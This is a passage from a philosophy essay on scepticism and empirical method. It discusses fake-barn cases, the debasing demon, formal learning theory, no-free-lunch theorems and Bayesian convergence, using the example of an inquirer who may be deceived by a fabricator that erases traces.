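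Some people may already have such a warning. Alvin Plantinga argued that people who believe in evolution without God have a reason to distrust their own minds. *The Theists Defeater* (2019) replies that theists face a problem at least as bad. A demon threatens knowledge only if deception is a live possibility, and Descartes's demon is at first a god who is not good enough to guarantee that our faculties are reliable.

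### The driver among fake barns

In 1976 Goldman described Henry, who is driving through the countryside and tells his son they are passing a barn. Henry doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road. By chance, he is looking at the only real barn. His belief is true and his eyes are working well, but Goldman judged that Henry does not know it is a barn.

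Internalists can say that Henry is justified and that knowledge requires something more. On Graham's scale, he has grade three but not grade four, since he could easily have looked at a façade. In Sosa's terms, his belief is apt, because he gets it right by using his eyesight on a real barn, and Sosa accepts that this gives Henry a basic kind of knowledge. The case is hardest for the excuse view, because if Henry does not know, his belief is not fully justified, and he needs an excuse for his true belief that he is looking at a barn. Defenders of that view therefore have a motive to say that Henry does know.

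Many people outside philosophy think the person in a fake-barn story knows that he is looking at a barn. In a survey that David Colaço and colleagues reported in 2014, members of the public on the whole said that he knew, though they were somewhat less willing to say so than in an ordinary case. Increasing the number of fakes made no difference, and older participants were less willing than younger ones to attribute knowledge. In 2015 John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw found that people usually attribute knowledge when bad luck threatens a true belief but does not affect why it is true, and are much less willing to do so when luck explains why the belief is true.

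Cases of the latter kind, such as reading the correct time from a stopped clock, are named after Edmund Gettier. Williamson reports that people in different cultures tend to agree that the person in a Gettier case lacks knowledge, but he warns that even a universal judgement may come from a mental shortcut that sometimes fails. People agree much less about the barn case, so a theory of justification should not depend heavily on the claim that Henry lacks knowledge.

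The inquirer's twin resembles Henry if fabricators are common in worlds like hers. The twin is right that she is alone, but she could easily have had the same evidence and been wrong. If this prevents her from knowing that she is alone, then on Williamson's view neither woman's belief is fully justified, and the supposed difference between them disappears. If Henry does have knowledge, as most people think, the twin may know that she is alone even though the inquirer, who reasoned just as well, does not.

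### A demon that corrupts reasons

Jonathan Schaffer introduced a different demon in 2010. The debasing demon leaves a belief's truth alone and corrupts its basis, which is whatever the person holds the belief because of. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, list the three claims behind it:

- Knowledge requires a belief that is properly based on the evidence.
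- Any belief can arise on an improper basis.
- It can always seem later that such a belief was properly based.

The demon might make the inquirer guess that she is alone and then give her the impression that she had worked it out from her surveys. The belief might be true, and the surveys might support it well, but they would not be the reason she holds it.

This demon threatens more beliefs than Descartes's does. A deceiver cannot make someone wrong about her own existence, but a debasing demon could make her believe in it for a bad reason. It could do the same with any theorem of logic or mathematics she believes.

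Bondy and Carter argue that the demon is impossible. On one kind of theory, a person bases a belief on something if she thinks it is a good reason for the belief. Once the demon convinces the inquirer that her surveys are a good reason, she does base her belief on them. On another kind of theory, the reason must cause the belief, but not every cause counts. Plantinga imagined being so startled at seeing someone that he spilled tea on his leg and came to believe that his leg hurt. Seeing her caused the belief but was not his reason for it. One way to exclude such cases is to require that the causal link express the person's own habits of thought. A bad reason that causes a belief only because a demon makes it do so would not meet this condition.

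Cunningham replies in *The Basis of Debasing Scepticism* that the demon need not supply a bad reason, because it could make someone believe without any reason at all. Even without a demon, someone may hold a belief out of prejudice or wishful thinking and sincerely defend it with arguments that have nothing to do with why she holds it. This seems right, and it makes debasement a more familiar danger than being a brain in a vat. The inquirer might like solitude so much that she would have believed she was alone whatever her surveys had shown.

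Debasement is nevertheless a smaller threat to empirical method than deception. The five-premise argument concerns a competent inquirer who follows the method and goes wrong. An inquirer who believes out of a love of solitude has not followed it, even if she thinks she has, so her case cannot show that following it leads to error. She can also take precautions, such as writing down before each survey what result would change her mind, and having a machine calculate the odds from her notes. Her hopes would not affect the machine's result. A demon that controlled her thoughts could still corrupt her reading of it, but her fabricator cannot control her thoughts. Her notes would also support the same conclusion for a reader without her motives, just as LIGO's estimate of one accidental match in 7,000 years would still hold if every analyst had believed in the signal because he wanted a Nobel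 Prize.

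## Whether any other method would do better

An inquirer can follow her method without a faulty step or a hidden motive, and the method may still be a bad one. According to premise 5, a method is defective if its correct use can lead to lasting error. Whether that is true depends on what "defective" means, and it could mean at least three things:

- The method fails in some possible world.
- Another method does better over the same worlds.
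- Someone who follows the method cannot recognize its limits.

### Failure in some possible world

If one possible failure makes a method defective, then every method that goes beyond its data is defective. Suppose a method leads from some observations to a conclusion that they don't entail. Then in some possible world the observations are the same but the conclusion is false. The method leads to the same conclusion there, because the observations are the same.

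Premise 5 counts only lasting errors, but these still include errors about things nobody will ever observe. A biologist who concludes that all ravens are black means to include ravens no one will see. A physicist who thinks that electrons in galaxies beyond our horizon have the same charge as ours could be wrong forever.

Computer scientists have proved similar results about learning from examples. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof that every algorithm for sorting things into two classes fails on some distribution of examples. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers learners who see more and more of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict the next digit. Whatever method they use, they fail on incomparably more sequences than they succeed on.

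Premise 5 is true in this sense of "defective", but it shows little about empirical method in particular. Only methods that never go beyond the data avoid this defect, and an inquirer who used one could never conclude that she was alone, even if she was.

### What she could settle in the long run

Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of what an inquirer can find out from a growing series of observations. It goes back to work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly developed it into a general account of scientific method in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). The theory treats a method as a rule that gives an answer, or none, for each finite series of observations. A method is reliable in the limit if, in every world under consideration, it eventually settles on the true answer and keeps it.

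Suppose for now that nobody removes traces, and that any other agents always leave one that the inquirer will eventually find. She could then answer "alone" until she finds a trace and "others" from then on. This rule is reliable in the limit, because she would be wrong only in a populated world, and only until she found the first trace.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) discusses the same rule using the question of whether all ravens are black. It points out that the inquirer will eventually have the right answer for good, but may never be certain that she has it. After forty years of blank surveys, the first trace could still turn up tomorrow. A more cautious inquirer who answered only when her observations entailed the answer would never be wrong, but in an empty world she would never answer.

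C. S. Peirce defended induction in this way in the nineteenth century. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, quotes his claim that the method, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Rudolf Carnap objected to a later defence of this kind, arguing that a guarantee about the long run does not help in the short run. The inquirer could answer "others" for her first thousand blank surveys and only then adopt the simple rule, and her method would still be reliable in the limit.

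Lin answers Carnap by also requiring stability, which means that an inquirer who has the true answer never gives it up. The odd method violates this in a populated world where the first trace appears at survey 2,000. The inquirer starts out right, switches to "alone" after survey 1,000, and switches back when the trace appears. Under the simple rule, she changes her answer at most once, from a false one to a true one. In the raven case, Lin proves that reliability and stability together rule out every method on which a run of black ravens ever counts as a reason to answer that some raven is not black.

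Learning theory also covers hypotheses that observation can neither prove nor refute with certainty. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, consider whether there are between one and three other intelligent life forms in the universe. Suppose an exhaustive space mission is looking for them. An inquirer can answer "no" until the mission finds one, "yes" while the count is between one and three, and "no" again once it reaches four. She will change her answer at most twice, and her last answer will be right as long as the mission eventually finds every life form.

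These guarantees do not depend on any prior, but they don't establish how long she will have to wait or how likely she is to be right today. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought learning theorists had given up too much. In *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1998), he called it an "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept of scientific method.

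### Two demons

ERASED removes the assumption that the inquirer will eventually find a trace if there are other agents. Because an erased world always looks the same to her as an empty one, any method gives her the same series of answers in both. She is wrong in the erased world if she settles on "alone", wrong in the empty one if she settles on "others", and fails in both if she never settles. So no method is reliable in the limit once ERASED is among the possibilities.

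*Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) gives this proof for a demon who always hides a white raven behind the inquirer's back. Suppose we weaken the standard and require only that she give the true answer infinitely often and the false one finitely often. No method can meet this standard in both worlds either, because it gives the same series of answers in each.

A responsive demon can defeat every method without hiding anything. Suppose the inquirer's surveys go on forever, and she wants to know whether she will find only finitely many traces or infinitely many. The demon looks at her current answer before each survey. If it is "finitely many", he shows her a trace. If it is "infinitely many", or if she has no answer, he shows her nothing. There are three possibilities:

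- She settles on "finitely many". From then on, every survey shows a trace, so there are infinitely many, and she is wrong.
- She settles on "infinitely many". From then on she finds nothing, so there are only finitely many, and she is wrong.
- She never settles on either answer, so she never arrives at the truth.

These possibilities cover every method, so no method is reliable in the limit for this question. Schulte and Juhl give the argument using the example of physicists who want to know whether there are finitely many kinds of elementary particle. The inquirer would not do better by choosing her answers at random, because the demon only has to react to each answer after she gives it.

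The complete record of her surveys would answer this question, unlike the question of whether she is alone. But she only ever has a finite part of the record, which could continue either way. Schulte and Juhl state that an inquirer can decide a hypothesis in the limit if and only if both the hypothesis and its denial can be written as a list of alternatives, each of which observation would eventually refute if it were false. "Finitely many traces" can be written this way, as "none, or at most one, or at most two" and so on. Its denial cannot, so no method can decide the hypothesis in the limit.

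The inquirer can still avoid settling on a false answer if she always goes by her latest survey, answering "infinitely many" after a trace and "finitely many" after a blank. She will settle on "finitely many" only if the traces stop, and on "infinitely many" only if every survey from some point on shows a trace, and she would be right in both cases. The demon can make her change her mind forever by alternating between traces and blanks. If she had good reason to assume that either the traces or the blanks would eventually stop, her rule would be reliable in the limit, since that assumption excludes endless alternation.

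The inquirer has a worse choice in ERASED. Any method that leads her to settle on an answer in an empty or an erased world will lead her to a false answer in one of them, so she can be sure of avoiding lasting error only by never settling on an answer.

### The best that any method can do

Kevin Kelly borrows a principle from computer science, that we can justify a procedure by proving that "no other method could do better". Since no method can be right in every empty, populated and erased world, the next question is which worlds to give up. Lin proposes three standards for a question like hers:

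- For each answer, the method finds the truth in almost all the worlds where that answer is true.
- No other method finds the truth in all the same worlds and in others besides.
- The method is stable.

"Almost all" has a technical meaning here: all but a negligible group. A group of worlds that contain other agents is negligible if, whatever the inquirer has observed so far in a world with others, she could later observe something that rules out the whole group but not the existence of others. Erased worlds are negligible in this sense because the next survey could always turn up a trace.

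Lin's main theorem implies that some methods for answering the inquirer's question meet all three standards. If she follows any of these methods, she never answers "others" before she has found a trace, and she settles on "alone" if no trace ever appears. The simple rule is one of these methods, and it fails only in erased worlds. Always answering "others" fails the first standard because it is wrong in every empty world, and suspending judgment also fails that standard.

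This is a strong reply to premise 5 on the comparative sense of "defective", but it depends on two choices. The first is to measure the size of a group of worlds by what she could observe next rather than by probability. On this measure, erased worlds could be negligible even if most inquirers live in them. Lin warns against ignoring a world because it is negligible, since every possible world is negligible on its own.

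The other choice is to ask a question with only two answers. If the inquirer asked which of EMPTY, POPULATED and ERASED was true, a method would have to be right in almost all empty worlds and in almost all erased ones. No method can do this, because the two kinds of world produce the same observations. Lin says that the account does not cover problems this hard. The theorem therefore supports the inquirer's conclusion that she is alone, but it gives her no reason to think ERASED false if she considers it as a separate hypothesis.

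### Certainty about a falsehood

A method might instead be defective because its users cannot recognize its limits. The inquirer's original calculation had this fault because it left out ERASED.

Bayesians often defend their method with a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1953. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, examine what happens when its guarantee fails. The theorem has three main conditions:

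- The inquirer's prior is countably additive. This means that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities.
- The complete series of observations would settle whether the hypothesis is true.
- She updates her credences by conditionalisation.

Under these conditions, her prior assigns probability 1 to the claim that her credence in the hypothesis will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

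The theorem does not apply to the choice between EMPTY and ERASED, because even the complete series of observations would not settle it. Where the theorem does apply, the probability of 1 comes from her own prior, and there may still be series of observations on which she never reaches the truth. Gong and colleagues call such a series deceptive if her credence approaches certainty in the wrong answer, which she cannot distinguish from certainty in the right one.

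They prove that deceptive series exist whenever the prior gives every possible finite series of observations a probability above zero and gives a probability of 1 to some hypothesis that could be false. Suppose someone is certain from the start that the proportion of heads in endless tosses of a coin will approach a fixed value. She will remain certain of this even if the proportion swings back and forth forever. The inquirer's original calculation similarly gave a probability of 1 to the claim that nobody had removed any traces.

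Gordon Belot complained in 2013 that Doob's theorem forces Bayesians to be certain of their own eventual success. In reply, Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, described priors that are not countably additive and give failure a positive probability. An inquirer with such a prior admits in advance that she could end up deceived, but Gong and colleagues show that this kind of modesty can be useless.

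Their example mixes two priors for the coin. The first is countably additive, does not depend on the order of the tosses, and gives every finite series a positive probability. The second is not countably additive. It gives every hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1, and gives 1 to any that is true of almost all sequences, in a topological sense of "almost all" close to Lin's. One such hypothesis is that the proportion of heads keeps swinging between values as close as you like to 0 and to 1.

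If the second prior has a weight of 25%, the inquirer admits a 25% chance of ending up certain of something false about this hypothesis. But on every sequence of tosses except one, her credence in the hypothesis eventually drops to zero and stays there, whether or not the hypothesis is true. After that, her earlier admission no longer affects what she believes or decides.

Nobody is likely to use such a prior, since the proof that it exists does not show how to construct one. But the example still shows that admitting fallibility is worth little unless the admission affects later credences. Once the inquirer includes ERASED, her admission keeps her credence in EMPTY below the 90% limit of the worked example, as she can work out herself.

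So an inquirer who uses empirical methods can recognize this limit, though she cannot list every hypothesis that would predict blank surveys. She could set aside some credence for possibilities she has not thought of, but she could not calculate how well they fit her evidence.

### Counting the errors

With probabilities, one can compare the alternatives directly. Of the 10,000 inquirers in the earlier example, 1,009 found no trace: 900 in empty worlds, 100 in erased ones and 9 in populated ones.

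| What they do after finding no trace | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence and answer "alone" | 900 | 109 | 0 |
| Always believe in others | 109 | 900 | 0 |
| Suspend judgment | 0 | 0 | 1,009 |

Always believing in others and following the evidence would both give the right answer for all 8,991 inquirers who found traces. Including these inquirers makes always believing in others look better, but the difference between the two policies comes entirely from the other 1,009.

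Suspending judgment avoids every error, so the comparison depends on how bad an error is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, following the evidence scores 900 − 109c and suspending judgment scores zero. Suspending judgment is therefore better only if an error is more than about eight times as bad as a right answer is good. An inquirer who is curious about her place in the world might not think an error is that bad, but she probably should if she is about to burn a valley. She can believe that she is probably alone and still refuse to risk killing anyone on the strength of that belief.

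Among these 1,009 inquirers, intuition would have to be right about 89% of the time to do as well as the evidence. If an inquirer's intuitions depend only on her own make-up and what she has observed, they will be the same in an erased world as in an empty one that matches it, and the proof about the first demon applies to them too. Intuition could do better only if some influence from the other agents reached her by a route the fabricator had missed. Her intuition would then work like an extra sense, and she could find out how far to trust it by testing it on questions whose answers she could check.

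Revelation has a similar problem. A voice telling the inquirer that there were others would be excellent evidence, provided she could rule out having imagined it. But the voice would be one more trace, and a thorough fabricator would silence it. If another agent told her that she was alone, the claim would be false because that agent would exist.

### How the comparison depends on the priors

Following the evidence did well in this count because there were nine times as many empty worlds as erased ones. The next table keeps the 9 unlucky inquirers but varies the mixture among the other 1,000.

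| Empty worlds | Erased worlds | Errors if all answer "alone" | Errors if all answer "others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 109 | 900 |
| 500 | 500 | 509 | 500 |
| 100 | 900 | 909 | 100 |

If erased worlds were more common than empty ones, always believing in others would do better than the simple rule. An inquirer who knew this could apply Bayes's rule and answer "others" even after blank surveys. But she cannot learn from her surveys which row of the table describes her situation, so she has to rely on the arguments about ERASED's prior.

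The problem is general. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, reviews proofs that for any two methods of induction there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" that favour the first as favour the second. He stresses that this result does not depend on all possibilities being equally likely. Belot similarly finds that no method of predicting binary sequences dominates all the others.

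The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose work Wolpert discusses, recommends meta-induction, relying on whichever methods have predicted best so far. This is sensible when methods make different predictions. But someone who believes EMPTY and someone who believes in a total fabrication both predict that the next survey will be blank, so their records will always be equally good.

Every empirical inference depends on background probabilities, and Huemer argues in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning* that observation, logic and the analysis of concepts cannot justify all of them. If he is right, the inquirer must rely on something besides her surveys even when she follows the evidence, which counts against empiricism as a theory of where all justification comes from. But it gives her no reason to stop making surveys. With the priors of the worked example, her best guess before surveying is "others",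 which is wrong in 900 of the 10,000 worlds. After surveying, she is wrong in only 109.

Whatever the priors, no method is right in every world where the simple rule is right and also in some other world, because any method that gets an erased world right must get the matching empty world wrong. A defender of premise 5 who says another method is better must therefore accept its failures in empty worlds and argue that erased worlds are probable enough to make up for them.

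### Whether being the best is enough

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the best available method may still not provide knowledge. No method consistently predicts the tosses of a fair coin better than guessing, but a person who guessed correctly did not know how the coin would land. Similarly, even if no method could beat the simple rule, the inquirer's twin in the empty world might still not know that she is alone.

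Fallibilists can agree that being unbeatable is not enough for knowledge. They also require good support, which a guess about a coin lacks because it is as likely to be wrong as right. The twin's belief has much better support, but many fallibilists would hesitate to call it knowledge at 89%. If ERASED had begun with a probability of one in a million, her claim to know would be far stronger. Still, fallibilists reject the demand that she first find evidence that excludes ERASED, since a similar demand would rule out any belief that goes beyond its data.

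Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, argues that non-sceptics need not accept either of two standard arguments for scepticism. He thinks the argument from underdetermination begs the question against them, and the argument based on entailment, like the one about having hands, rests on contentious assumptions. The twin, for example, need not accept that EMPTY and ERASED are equally well supported just because they fit the same surveys. But comparing methods does not give her a reason to think ERASED less probable.

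The sceptic's reply also does not change how the methods rank. Even if people could never know whether they were alone, an inquirer who had to decide whether to burn a valley would still want the method that made her least likely to be wrong about who lived there.
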